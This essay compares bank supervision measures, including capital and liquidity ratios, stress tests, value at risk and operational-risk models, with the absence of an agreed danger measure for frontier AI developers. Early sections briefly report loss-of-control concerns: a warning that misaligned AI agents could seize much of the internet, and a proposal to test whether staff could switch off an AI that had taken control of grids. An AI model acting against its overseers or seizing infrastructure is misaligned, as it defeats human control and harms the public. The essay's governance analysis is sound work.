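# Measuring danger from frontier AI: what could stand in for bank capital and liquidity ratios

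## What bank supervisors can measure and AI supervisors cannot

In supervision, public officials continuously oversee named firms, and can demand information from them and use judgement about how to act on it. The classic case is banking, which American states began supervising in the early 1800s. The federal government joined them after 1863, and three federal agencies now share the work with the states. By 2026 some technologists and lawyers were arguing that the companies behind the most capable AI models should be supervised in a similar way.

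Bank supervisors start from accepted measures of how much of its own money a bank has at stake, how much cash it could raise quickly, and how much it has lost in the past. AI supervisors have no accepted measure of how dangerous a model is, or of how dangerous a company has become by building it.

### How supervision differs from rule-making

Rules set out in advance what every bank of a given kind must do. A supervisor looks at one bank and asks whether the people running it understand the risks they are taking. Examiners also check that banks follow the rules, but the distinctive part of supervision is addressing risks the rules don't cover. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* explains that no set of rules can anticipate every risk. It compares examiners to referees, who watch the game without playing and give increasingly stern warnings.

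Examiners meet managers and staff, read internal documents and follow the daily business. Chris Hughes writes in *AI Companies Need "Close Supervision"* (2026), an opinion piece for the *Financial Times*, that their main task is to judge how well the leadership manages risk, which takes more than checking that the paperwork is complete. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills reduces the method to two elements, the power to gather a firm's unpublished information and discretion over how to act on it.

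Most of what a supervisor tells a bank is not legally binding. Banks usually comply anyway, as Tarullo observes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). They do so partly because supervisors also have formal powers. Supervisors can order a large bank to drop a line of business, cap its growth, force out its managers and, at the extreme, close it, according to Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law specialist at the University of Wyoming, in remarks that ifeng Tech's *Anthropic Proposes "Bank-Style Supervision"* (2026) relayed from CNBC. In the early decades, the main federal remedy was to shut the bank, which was so drastic that officials often chose not to act. Congress later added milder powers, including cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and fines in 1978.

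Examiners visit smaller banks at intervals, but a few very large banks each have a dedicated team that watches them all year. The Federal Reserve set up its programme for these banks in 2010, after the financial crisis exposed deficiencies in their supervision. In January 2024 it covered eight banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. Each team gets to know its bank's strategy and controls in depth, while other staff compare several banks on a single subject to spot anything unusual at one of them. A team leader generally serves at most five years, to keep some independence.

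Supervision on this scale is expensive. It makes sense for firms that are few, hard for outsiders to understand, quick to change and capable of hurting many people who never dealt with them. Tarullo singles out two of these features in banks, opaque balance sheets and products that can grow very fast. American nuclear plants, which have resident inspectors, and the leading AI developers share some of the other features.

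### What capital, liquidity and loss records stand for

A bank lends out money that comes mostly from depositors and lenders, who must be repaid in full. The bank doesn't owe shareholders their money back, so losses on bad loans come out of the shareholders' money first. That money is the bank's capital, and a bank with plenty of it can make bad mistakes and still repay everyone it owes.

Liquidity is cash and assets, such as government bonds, that a bank can turn into cash within days. A bank needs it because depositors may all ask for their money in the same week, even if the bank's loans are sound. A loss history is a record of past losses, such as how many mortgages of a certain type defaulted each year and how much the bank lost to fraud. Large banks make so many loans that this record gives a fair idea of what an ordinary bad year looks like.

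None of these directly measures the chance that a bank will fail, which is what the public wants to limit. Tarullo treats this as the distinctive problem of bank regulation. Bank regulators have to rely on surrogates such as capital and liquidity because no instrument can measure the risk of failure, whereas an environmental regulator can measure what comes out of a chimney. No one aims for zero risk either, since a bank that took none could hold little besides US Treasury debt and would lend to no household or business. Setting a capital requirement therefore means choosing how much lending to give up for how much safety.

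Bank supervisors cannot measure danger directly either. They use capital and liquidity ratios, which they can measure, as a proxy. These ratios are a decent proxy for two reasons. Their link to failure is partly arithmetic, since a bank whose losses exceed its capital cannot repay everyone. Banks have also failed often enough, in enough countries, for researchers to check afterwards how well the ratios had predicted failure.

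### The missing number for AI

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. These models write software, answer research-level questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help.

People worry mainly about two kinds of harm from frontier AI. One is misuse, in which AI helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer systems, when they could not have done so alone. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents (programs pursuing aims their makers did not intend) could seize much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of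 damage. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models from the main developers, said his team had not seen the mix of stealth and unprecedented ability that people fear. ifeng Tech carried both statements. They do not strictly contradict each other, but a reader cannot combine them into one estimate. An agreed measure would at least give the two men a specific result to argue about.

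In the essay containing that warning, Amodei also promised outside evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026) and cited bank supervision as a precedent. It is much less clear what these evaluators would measure.

Banking and nuclear power each have a common measure of risk, though people dispute both measures. Banks and their supervisors use value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on, say, one trading day in a hundred. Nuclear engineers use core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that would damage the reactor's core. For AI, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, find no settled science of assessment. This is an insiders' view, since Nguyen was chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency and Tabassi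 was chief AI advisor at the federal standards institute, NIST.

Their reasons are practical. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer tells them apart. Results come without a stated uncertainty. A certificate becomes less informative as the developer keeps changing the system. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* likewise describes systems that evolve faster than the methods for evaluating them.

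Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that test results alone cannot express this combination, so even with better tests, supervisors would need other information to measure risk. A test may show that a model can explain a step in making a toxin. To estimate the risk, someone must also estimate who would ask, what else they would need, what would stop them and how many people would suffer. For loss of control, there is no relevant historical record for estimating its likelihood.

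The harms from AI also cannot be added up. Bank losses are all measured in money, but deaths from a pathogen, stolen data and a general loss of trust have no common unit. Even *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which proposes that every developer set a numerical limit on the risk it will tolerate, admits that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given standard of safeguards keeps the risk below the limit.

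### What a usable number would need

Banking shows that a supervisor can get by with an imperfect proxy. But a number has to meet some conditions before an official can hold a company to it:

1. Every firm works it out in the same way.
2. An outsider can check it.
3. It moves with the danger.
4. It is hard to game, meaning that a firm cannot easily improve the number while leaving the danger where it was.
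5. Crossing a given level has a consequence that everyone knows beforehand.

AI developers do not yet share a common definition of danger. They write their own capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model calls for stronger protections. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers treat a threshold as a point at which to halt release or development, while others treat it as a point at which to tighten security. In American aviation, by contrast, the federal regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded developers' safety policies, gave every developer less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition. Several developers also measured their risk against that of competitors, which is worse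 than being vague because the relative figure would stay the same if they all became less safe together.

A bank examiner can ask for the loan files, but outside testers of AI models get access at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. In early AI audits, the developer often chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope, and sometimes could veto unfavorable findings, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Ziegler told CNBC that outside testing can reveal whether a model is able to do a dangerous task, but that judging the whole system may require examining its instructions, tools, permissions, security controls and logs. Even with that access, testers may miss a serious risk that appears only under a combination of conditions they didn't try.

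The requirement that a measure rise and fall with the danger is probably the hardest to meet, and the easiest to forget once a number looks respectable. The headcount of a company's safety department is easy to define and audit, but it could double while the models became far more dangerous. Test scores come closer, but small changes in the wording of a question can shift them. The scores may also be too low because testers gave a model less computing time or poorer tools than its later users will have. Ziosi and colleagues warn that any single figure can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

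The conditions also conflict with each other. A fixed, published formula makes firms comparable, but it also lets each firm tailor its behavior to the formula. Hughes would have AI supervisors base stress tests on scenarios that the company has not seen in advance, which makes rehearsal harder. However, a test that changes every year is poorly suited to comparing one year with the next.

Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that discovering a risk does not guarantee action on it, and that for now the two are only loosely connected. Ziegler's team can document a danger that the developer missed and force it to make an informed decision before release, but they cannot veto the release. A number with no settled consequence may still inform people, but the company can proceed regardless.

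### Three questions that people merge

People who ask for "a number for AI risk" are usually combining three separate questions: how dangerous the model is, how well its developer manages the danger, and how much harm society could absorb if something went wrong anyway.

A model's capabilities, its developer's safeguards and a country's ability to limit the harm can vary independently. A model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous whoever holds it, but a developer that limits its users, monitors how they use it and guards the files against theft may be managing that danger well. A weaker model may do more damage if it is handled carelessly. The same outbreak would also kill fewer people in a country with spare hospital beds and a quick vaccine programme.

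The Federal Reserve rates the largest banks it supervises separately on capital, on liquidity, and on governance and controls. The governance rating covers the board, the risk managers and matters such as cybersecurity. Examiners have no ratio for it, so they rely largely on observation and questioning. A capital ratio mainly shows how large a loss a bank could absorb before its creditors start losing money. It also reflects some of the danger, because riskier assets require more capital.

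A bank's shareholders bear its losses first, so the capital that absorbs them is inside the bank, where an examiner can measure it. Harm from a misused AI model falls on people outside the developer. The developer's money could compensate some of them afterwards, but it would not stop an epidemic. Most of the capacity to absorb such harm depends on hospitals, on how fast software companies can repair a flaw, and on whether engineers can still run a power grid by hand. Hughes comes close to testing this capacity by proposing that developers prove their staff could override or switch off an AI system that had gained control of grids, payments or transport. Even that would test the developer's readiness more than the grid's, and a supervisor with authority only over developers could observe little of the capacity outside them.

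## How capital and liquidity ratios work and where they mislead

The amount of capital a bank holds doesn't by itself show whether it has enough. Six billion dollars would be a lot for a regional lender but little for JPMorgan Chase. Supervisors therefore divide capital by some measure of what the bank could lose. Most of the problems with the resulting ratio come from that measure.

The common formulas come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from more than two dozen countries. Its standards have legal force only in countries that write them into their own rules. The current set, Basel III, is the Committee's response to the financial crisis that began in 2007.

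### Capital with and without risk weights

The main capital ratio is:

common-equity ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

Common equity is the money shareholders have invested plus the profits the bank has kept, after some deductions. To get risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk and adds up the results. A company loan with a weight of 100% counts in full, while a government bond with a weight of 0% adds nothing, so the bank needs no capital against it.

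Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, common equity must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. Two broader measures also count some debt that can absorb losses. Tier 1 capital, which adds bonds with no repayment date, must reach 6%. Total capital, which adds some long-term debt that ranks behind depositors, must reach 8%.

The leverage ratio leaves the weights out:

leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposures

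Total exposures include commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet, such as promises to lend. The minimum leverage ratio is 3%. The Basel Committee's *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* describes it as a "backstop" to the risk-weighted capital ratio.

Take a bank with assets of 100. It has funded them with 80 of deposits, 14 of long-term bonds and 6 of common equity.

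| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Company loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

The common-equity ratio is 6/60, or 10%. The leverage ratio is 6/100, or 6%. (A real bank would also add amounts for trading losses and for operational risk, meaning losses from things like fraud and failed computer systems.)

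If the bank sells its government bonds and lends the 20 to companies instead, it becomes riskier. Its leverage ratio stays at 6%, but its weighted ratio falls to 6/80, or 7.5%. This sensitivity to risk is a good argument for weights, as long as the weights are right.

### From payout limits to closure

Banks face restrictions well before their capital ratio falls to the 4.5% minimum. The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* adds a "conservation buffer" of 2.5%, so the restrictions begin below 7%. A bank below that level can go on lending as usual, but it has to keep part of its earnings instead of paying them out in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses.

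| Common-equity ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | None |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | 40% |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 60% |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |

Suppose a few borrowers go bust and the example bank writes off company loans worth 2. The loss is only 2% of the bank's assets, but it comes out of capital, which falls by a third to 4. Risk-weighted assets fall to 58, so the ratio drops to 4/58, or 6.9%, just inside the range where payouts are limited. The bank must keep 40% of what it earns, and if it made no profit it can pay out nothing.

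The example counts only common equity. A real bank with no other kind of capital would by this point have fallen below the 8% minimum for total capital, and the Committee would bar it from paying out anything. This is one reason banks also issue debt-like capital.

National authorities can raise the requirement by up to 2.5 percentage points when credit is growing dangerously fast. They normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect at once so that banks can draw on the capital in a downturn. The most important global banks face a further surcharge.

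Under a 1991 US law, supervisors take stronger action as a bank's capital ratios fall, a system known as prompt corrective action. An insured bank counts as well capitalized if its ratios are at least 6.5% for common equity, 8% for Tier 1 capital, 10% for total capital and 5% for leverage. If its common-equity ratio falls below 4.5% or its leverage ratio below 4%, it is undercapitalized. It must then submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and it faces limits on growth and dividends. If either ratio falls below 3%, supervisors can make the bank raise money or replace its managers. Once its tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets, they must normally appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days.

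The example bank would reach that last point after total losses of about 4.1, with 1.9 of capital still on its books. Congress wanted supervisors to close banks before their capital ran out, because a failing bank's loans usually sell for less than their book value. The fixed levels also make it harder for supervisors to put off a decision.

### Liquidity as a 30-day ratio

Capital protects depositors against bad loans, but it doesn't help a bank find cash on a Tuesday afternoon. In the crisis that began in 2007, many banks got into difficulty despite adequate capital because they had managed their cash badly, as the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2013) recounts. The Committee's answer was the liquidity coverage ratio:

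liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over a 30-day stress

In normal times, a bank's liquidity coverage ratio must be at least 100%. The numerator is cash and assets the bank can sell at once with little or no loss, chiefly government bonds. The denominator is an estimate of the bank's net cash outflows over 30 days. To calculate it, the bank multiplies each type of funding by the share that the Basel Committee assumes will leave in that time, adds up the results, and subtracts the money it expects to receive. It may count those receipts only up to 75% of the outflows, so it always needs some liquid assets.

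The assumed share is usually 5% for insured deposits from households with an established relationship with the bank, and at least 10% for less stable household deposits. It rises to 40% for most uninsured deposits from ordinary companies and 100% for most money from other financial firms.

Suppose the example bank has 50 of stable household deposits and 30 of uninsured company deposits, and expects no inflows. The coverage ratio assumes that customers withdraw 5% of the household deposits and 40% of the company deposits, an outflow of 14.5. The bank holds 20 of government bonds, so its ratio is 20/14.5, or 138%. But the assumed outflow is only 18% of total deposits, and the bank would still use up all 20 if customers withdrew a quarter of their deposits.

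After that the bank has to sell loans. Suppose it needs another 10 quickly and can sell mortgages only at a tenth below their book value. It must sell mortgages with a book value of 11.1 and takes a loss of 1.1, nearly a fifth of its capital. A bank that was only short of cash can become insolvent this way, and depositors who suspect this have a reason to withdraw their money early.

A bank that falls below 100% faces no fixed penalty. The Committee wants banks to use their liquid assets in an emergency, because a reserve they can't use wouldn't help them. The bank has to explain the shortfall, and the supervisor decides how to respond based on its cause and size. The 30-day period is meant to give managers and officials time to act. The Committee also warned that the ratio was insufficient on its own and that its assumptions might not fit every period of stress.

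### Stress tests

Ordinary capital ratios describe a bank as it was at the end of the last quarter. In a stress test, the supervisor imagines a severe recession, estimates each bank's losses and income during it, and works out how low its capital ratio would fall.

Suppose a recession in which 7% of the example bank's company loans and 1% of its mortgages go bad. The bank loses 2.8 on the companies and 0.4 on the mortgages, and earns 1.0 from its other business. Capital falls from 6 to 3.8 and risk-weighted assets fall to 57, so the ratio drops from 10% to 6.7%. In the United States, a large bank's stress buffer is set by how far its ratio falls in the stress test, plus an allowance for planned dividends. According to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, the requirement is the 4.5% minimum, plus this buffer of at least 2.5%, plus any surcharge for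 the most important banks. A fall of 3.3 points would give the example bank a requirement of at least 7.8%.

The Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) covered 32 banks. In its scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall 30%, commercial property prices 39% and share prices 58%. Together the banks lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined common-equity ratio drops from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, but every bank stays above its minimum.

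The drop of 1.6 points was smaller than the previous year's 1.8, but that doesn't show that the banks had become safer. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026) break down the change. Heavier loan losses and smaller gains on bonds each made the result 0.2 points worse, while higher projected interest income improved it by 0.5. Part of that income came from real growth in lending, and part from the scenario, in which the ten-year interest rate falls only to 2.3%, compared with 1.0% in the 2025 scenario. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes the good result to this change in the scenario. The 2025 result had a similar problem. The Federal Reserve attributed part of that year's small decline to unintended volatility in its models, according to RegReport's *Fed’s 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025).

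The 2026 stress test did not change how much capital the banks must hold, because the Federal Reserve had frozen their stress buffers until 2027 while it revised its models. It approved the changes by 6 votes to 1 in September 2026. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will average results over two years and ask for comments on its scenarios and models annually. Averaging makes the requirement steadier, but a real deterioration takes longer to show up in full. Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes in them, but also lets a bank work out which assets lead to lower requirements.

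### What makes the arithmetic possible

All these calculations depend on things that banking developed over a long time, including audited accounts. Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes, so the figure is only as reliable as the bank's accounts. But outsiders check those accounts against common standards, and people who fake them can go to prison.

Supervisors also have records of past defaults. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) says that 1.6% of American bank loans were in arrears at the end of 2025, against a long-run average of about 3%. A supervisor can therefore see that 2025 was a good year and that a forecast based on it alone would be too optimistic. Liquidity assumptions also rely on past experience. A country may use a run-off rate of 3% for its safest deposits, instead of the usual 5%, only if it can show that such deposits ran off at a rate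 below 3% in an earlier period of comparable stress.

Bonds and shares have market prices, so a bank can value much of what it holds without relying on its own judgment. The Basel Committee wants liquid assets to have a pricing formula that is easy to calculate and uses public inputs. Market prices also provide a check on the bank as a whole. The Federal Reserve tracks the cost of insuring against a large bank's default, and a market leverage ratio that uses the stock market value of the bank's equity instead of its book value. Both can change on any trading day, before the bank publishes its next accounts.

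Banks measure every loss in money, so the same capital can absorb losses from a bad mortgage, a fraud and a fall in a bond's price.

Even with all of it, the ratios have misled supervisors badly.

### One portfolio, many risk weights

In the standardized approach, the regulator sets the risk weights. Since the mid-2000s, under Basel II, many large banks have been able to use their own models instead, with their supervisor's approval. Such a bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and how much it would then lose, and a formula turns those estimates into a weight. The idea was that banks know their borrowers better than a regulator does. They probably do, but they also have an incentive to estimate low, because lower weights reduce the capital they must hold.

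In *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013), the Basel Committee asked 32 large international banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky each one was. Because of these differences, banks with a true capital ratio of 10% could report anything from 8% to 12% on identical loans, though most fell within a narrower range.

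The Committee also looked at the actual loan books of more than 100 banks and concluded that up to three-quarters of the variation in their risk weights came from real differences in what they held. But anyone comparing two banks had no easy way to separate those differences from the rest of the variation. The results for trading portfolios were worse. In a companion exercise, also from 2013, 15 banks calculated the capital needed for one diversified set of trades, and their answers ranged from about 13 million to about 34 million euros.

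*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), by the economists Behn, Haselmann and Vig, suggests that many of these differences did not come from honest estimates. German banks moved their loan portfolios onto internal models in stages, so the economists could compare modelled loans with loans still under the standard weights. The banks underestimated default rates on the modelled loans by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Those loans had lower risk weights than the others, yet they defaulted more often and lost more money. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the loan officers knew about the risk, even though the figures sent to the supervisor left it out.

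A small change in the example bank's risk estimates can raise its capital ratio substantially, even if the bank sells no loans and raises no capital. If its model gives mortgages a risk weight of 20% instead of the standard 50%, risk-weighted assets fall from 60 to 48 and the capital ratio rises from 10% to 12.5%. If the model also gives company loans a weight of 60%, risk-weighted assets fall to 32 and the ratio rises to 18.8%.

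The Committee responded with the output floor. A bank that uses models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the standard weights, and it can't report less than 72.5% of that total. For the example bank the floor is 72.5% of 60, or 43.5, so the ratio can't exceed 6/43.5, or 13.8%. The floor removes none of the gain from the first change, because 48 is above 43.5, but it removes most of the gain from the second. A bank can still use its models to report risk-weighted assets up to 27.5% below the standard total.

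American regulators proposed to go further in March 2026. Under their plan, banks with at least $700 billion in assets would make one calculation instead of the current two, using standardized methods for loans (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026). Banks could still use some modelling for trading risk, but they would calculate operational risk with a formula that involves no modelling (Mayer Brown, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*, 2026). The plan was not yet final on December 1, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026).

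Standard weights are harder to manipulate but cruder. Two company loans with the same weight can differ a lot in risk, and a bank under pressure to raise its profits will tend to pick the riskier one because it pays more.

### Whether the simpler ratio works better

In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros, then at the Bank of England, asked whether supervisors need risk weights. They pointed out that the first Basel agreement ran to 30 pages and Basel III to 616. A large bank using models might need more than 200 million calculations to work out its capital ratio.

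They then took about 100 large banks as they stood at the end of 2006 and checked which measures separated the banks that later failed from those that survived. The simpler leverage ratio did so to a statistically significant degree, but the risk-weighted ratio did not. Measures that used the market value of a bank's shares did better than those that relied on its accounts.

This result calls for caution because it comes from one crisis, in which losses fell heavily on assets that the weights had treated as very safe. Also, most large banks outside North America faced no leverage requirement in 2006, so they had little reason to adjust their business to the leverage ratio. Once the ratio has consequences, banks will look for assets that are risky for their size. The example bank could do this quickly by swapping its bonds for company loans.

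The opposite complaint came up in the United States. When the leverage ratio is the requirement that binds, a bank needs as much capital for a Treasury bond as for a risky loan, so it may decide that dealing in Treasuries isn't worthwhile. The Federal Reserve gave this as its reason when regulators loosened the leverage rule for the largest banks in November 2025.

The Basel Committee keeps both the risk-weighted capital ratio and the leverage ratio, and each covers a weakness of the other. A bank that understates its risk weights still has to meet the leverage ratio, while the risk-weighted ratio should fall if a bank buys many risky assets. A bank can manipulate both at once, but that is harder than manipulating one.

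### Value at risk in 2007 and 2008

For securities that a bank buys and sells every day, the usual measure was value at risk, the loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Banks often calculate it by applying each day's price changes from the past year or two to their current portfolio, ranking the resulting profits and losses, and reading off the loss at the cutoff for the worst 1% of days.

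Anyone with the bank's daily results can check this number, an advantage that capital ratios lack. In 250 trading days, a bank should lose more than this amount on two or three days. The Basel rules of the time allowed four such days before any penalty. From the fifth, the supervisor could raise the multiplier used to set the bank's capital requirement for trading, and at ten or more it presumed that the model was faulty.

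UBS counted about thirty such days in 2007 and about fifty in 2008. Other banks also had far more than they should have, often in clusters. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the firm was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. If returns followed the bell curve that this description assumes, even one such day would not be expected in the life of the universe, so the sensible conclusion was that the curve was wrong.

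Banks had fitted their models to data from the calm years before the crisis, when prices moved little and house prices across America had not fallen together for decades. The resulting low figures allowed banks to hold large positions against little capital. Value at risk also doesn't measure how large the loss is on the one day in a hundred when it exceeds the figure. Two portfolios can both have a value at risk of $10 million even if one would lose $11 million on its worst day and the other $2 billion.

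Banks could also manipulate the number. In January 2012, a JPMorgan Chase unit that was over its limit switched to a new model that halved its value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to a US Senate investigation published in 2013. The switch didn't change the trades themselves, which went on to lose more than $6 billion.

The Basel Committee has since replaced value at risk in its trading rules with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Banks must calibrate it to a period of severe stress, however long ago that was, so that recent calm years don't make risk look low. Expected shortfall also takes some account of the size of extreme losses. Its accuracy still depends on the next crisis being something like an earlier one.

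### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits from technology start-ups. When deposits surged in 2020 and 2021, it put much of the money into long-term bonds. These bonds carried almost no danger of default, and most had government backing and low risk weights. Then interest rates rose, and older bonds with low rates fell in value.

An accounting rule kept most of Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses out of its capital ratio. A bank that says it will hold a bond to maturity can keep it on the books at roughly what it paid. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of unrealized pre-tax losses on such bonds and about $14 billion of common equity, but it reported a common-equity ratio of 12%.

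The example bank can make the same mistake. If the market value of its 20 government bonds falls by 15%, it loses 3, half its capital. Counting that loss, its ratio would be 3/60, or 5%, and it would have to keep everything it earns. But if it has labelled the bonds "held to maturity", it still reports 10%.

The label is harmless as long as depositors stay. About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and many of the customers knew each other and shared the investors who advised them. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. By the morning of March 10 they had asked for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank that day.

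Silicon Valley Bank didn't have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, because American regulators had relaxed the rules for banks of its kind in 2019. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) estimated that under the older rules the bank's liquid assets would have been about 9% short of the requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The ratio would have been a useful warning, though a mild one given what followed. The Basel Committee assumes that ordinary companies will withdraw 40% of their uninsured deposits over a month, but Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw more than 80% of all its deposits in two days.

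A stress test might not have helped either. Silicon Valley Bank was not due for its first one until 2024, and the Federal Reserve's main scenarios had interest rates falling in a recession, which makes bonds more valuable. The main scenario for 2026 also has rates falling, as they usually do in recessions, so a bank with the same weakness would look better in it.

Tarullo writes that the three sizeable banks that failed in spring 2023 mostly complied with the rules before they rapidly deteriorated. People still disagree about whether the capital and liquidity rules should have been stricter, although almost everyone also blamed the supervisors.

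At present, only the largest American banks must count changes in the market value of bonds they might sell when they calculate their common equity. One part of the March 2026 plan would extend this requirement to smaller but still large banks, with five years to adjust, according to Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026). Silicon Valley Bank was in that group, but Barr's review put the effect on its capital at only $1.9 billion, which would have left its ratio above 10%. The $15 billion loss was on bonds the bank had promised to keep, and banks could still leave losses on such bonds out of the calculation.

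### What the ratios still do

Bank supervisors still use ratios despite these problems. A bank with a common-equity ratio of 3% is clearly in trouble, and supervisors have a list of actions they can or must take. Ratios are much less reliable for telling a good bank from a very good one. Over 99% of American banks counted as well capitalized at the end of 2025, and Silicon Valley Bank did too before it failed, so the label is little help to an examiner deciding which bank to visit first.

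Regulators have also been able to correct these failures, because the failures and the losses were on record. The Committee could add a floor under the weights when they proved too flexible, and change the formula when value at risk ignored the worst days. But the correction usually came after the damage, and a supervisor of frontier AI developers would not want to wait for damage to learn which term was missing from a formula.

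How much capital is enough is a political choice, even with a better formula. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* explains that regulators can lower requirements by cutting the ratio or by changing how banks calculate their risk-weighted assets. The American rules and proposals since 2025 do both, and together they would reduce the capital that banks have to hold. Small banks can choose to meet a leverage ratio instead of the risk-weighted ones, and one of the final rules lowered it from 9% to 8%, effective July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026). Changes to how banks calculate risk-weighted assets are harder for the public to follow, because the headline minimum stays at 4.5% while the amount of capital needed to meet it falls.

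Supervisors get the most from a ratio when they can also see the figures used to calculate it. Silicon Valley Bank's annual accounts listed the market value of its bonds next to the value it used for its capital, so anyone could calculate the $15 billion difference.

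## Bank operational risk, AI catastrophe and the shortage of loss data

Operational risk, such as fraud or a failed computer system, resembles the danger from AI more than any other risk that banks hold capital against. A bank's balance sheet doesn't show how much operational risk the bank has. Most of the losses are small, such as a payment sent to the wrong account, but very rarely a single employee or a faulty system loses billions. In January 2008, Société Générale announced that one trader's hidden bets had cost it €4.9 billion.

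For about a decade, international rules encouraged large banks to estimate the size of extreme operational losses with their own models. The Basel Committee later abandoned the method, even though banks had recorded many thousands of operational losses. AI supervisors would start with far fewer records, and none of the catastrophe they most want to prevent.

### The worst year in a thousand

Basel II called its most ambitious method the Advanced Measurement Approach. A bank had to hold enough capital to cover its operational losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. In the usual version, the bank calculated this in three steps:

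1. It fitted a curve to the number of losses per year.
2. It fitted another curve to the size of the losses.
3. A computer drew a number of losses for an imaginary year, drew a size for each and added them up. It repeated this perhaps a million times, and the capital requirement was the total that only 0.1% of the imaginary years exceeded.

The second step is the difficult one. Suppose a bank has 20 losses a year above $1 million. In five years, the minimum history that Basel II normally required, it records 100. When the largest losses dominate the total, the worst year in a thousand is roughly the year with the largest single loss, which is one of about 20,000 over that period. The bank has to estimate the size of that loss from a sample of 100.

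Suppose also that the sizes follow a Pareto curve, a common choice for data with a few huge values. The chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars is then x^(−1/k), where a larger k makes very large losses more common. Only one loss in 20,000 exceeds 20,000^k million dollars. If the bank estimates k at 0.8, that threshold is about $2.8 billion. But with 100 losses, the bank can estimate k only to within about 0.16 either way, at 95% confidence. That range, from 0.64 to 0.96, puts the threshold between $570 million and $13.5 billion.

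Fifty years of data would still leave a range from about $1.7 billion to $4.5 billion, and few banks stay the same for that long. The calculation also assumes that the Pareto curve holds far beyond the largest loss on record. Banks added other banks' losses and scenarios written by their own managers to their data, but someone then had to judge how relevant another bank's fraud was.

Nor could anyone check an estimate of a one-in-a-thousand-year loss against later results. Value at risk failed badly in 2007, but banks' daily results exposed the failure within months. A ten-year record has only a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand year, so a model that is wrong by a factor of ten can look accurate for decades.

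### Size and past losses as proxies

The Basel Committee proposed dropping the method in March 2016 and settled on a replacement in December 2017. Its reasons were the complexity of the models and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' capital figures hard to compare. The new formula is:

operational-risk capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator measures a bank's size from its interest, fees and trading results, averaged over three years. The component is 12% of the first €1 billion of that indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above. The multiplier brings in past losses:

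internal loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business indicator component)^0.8)

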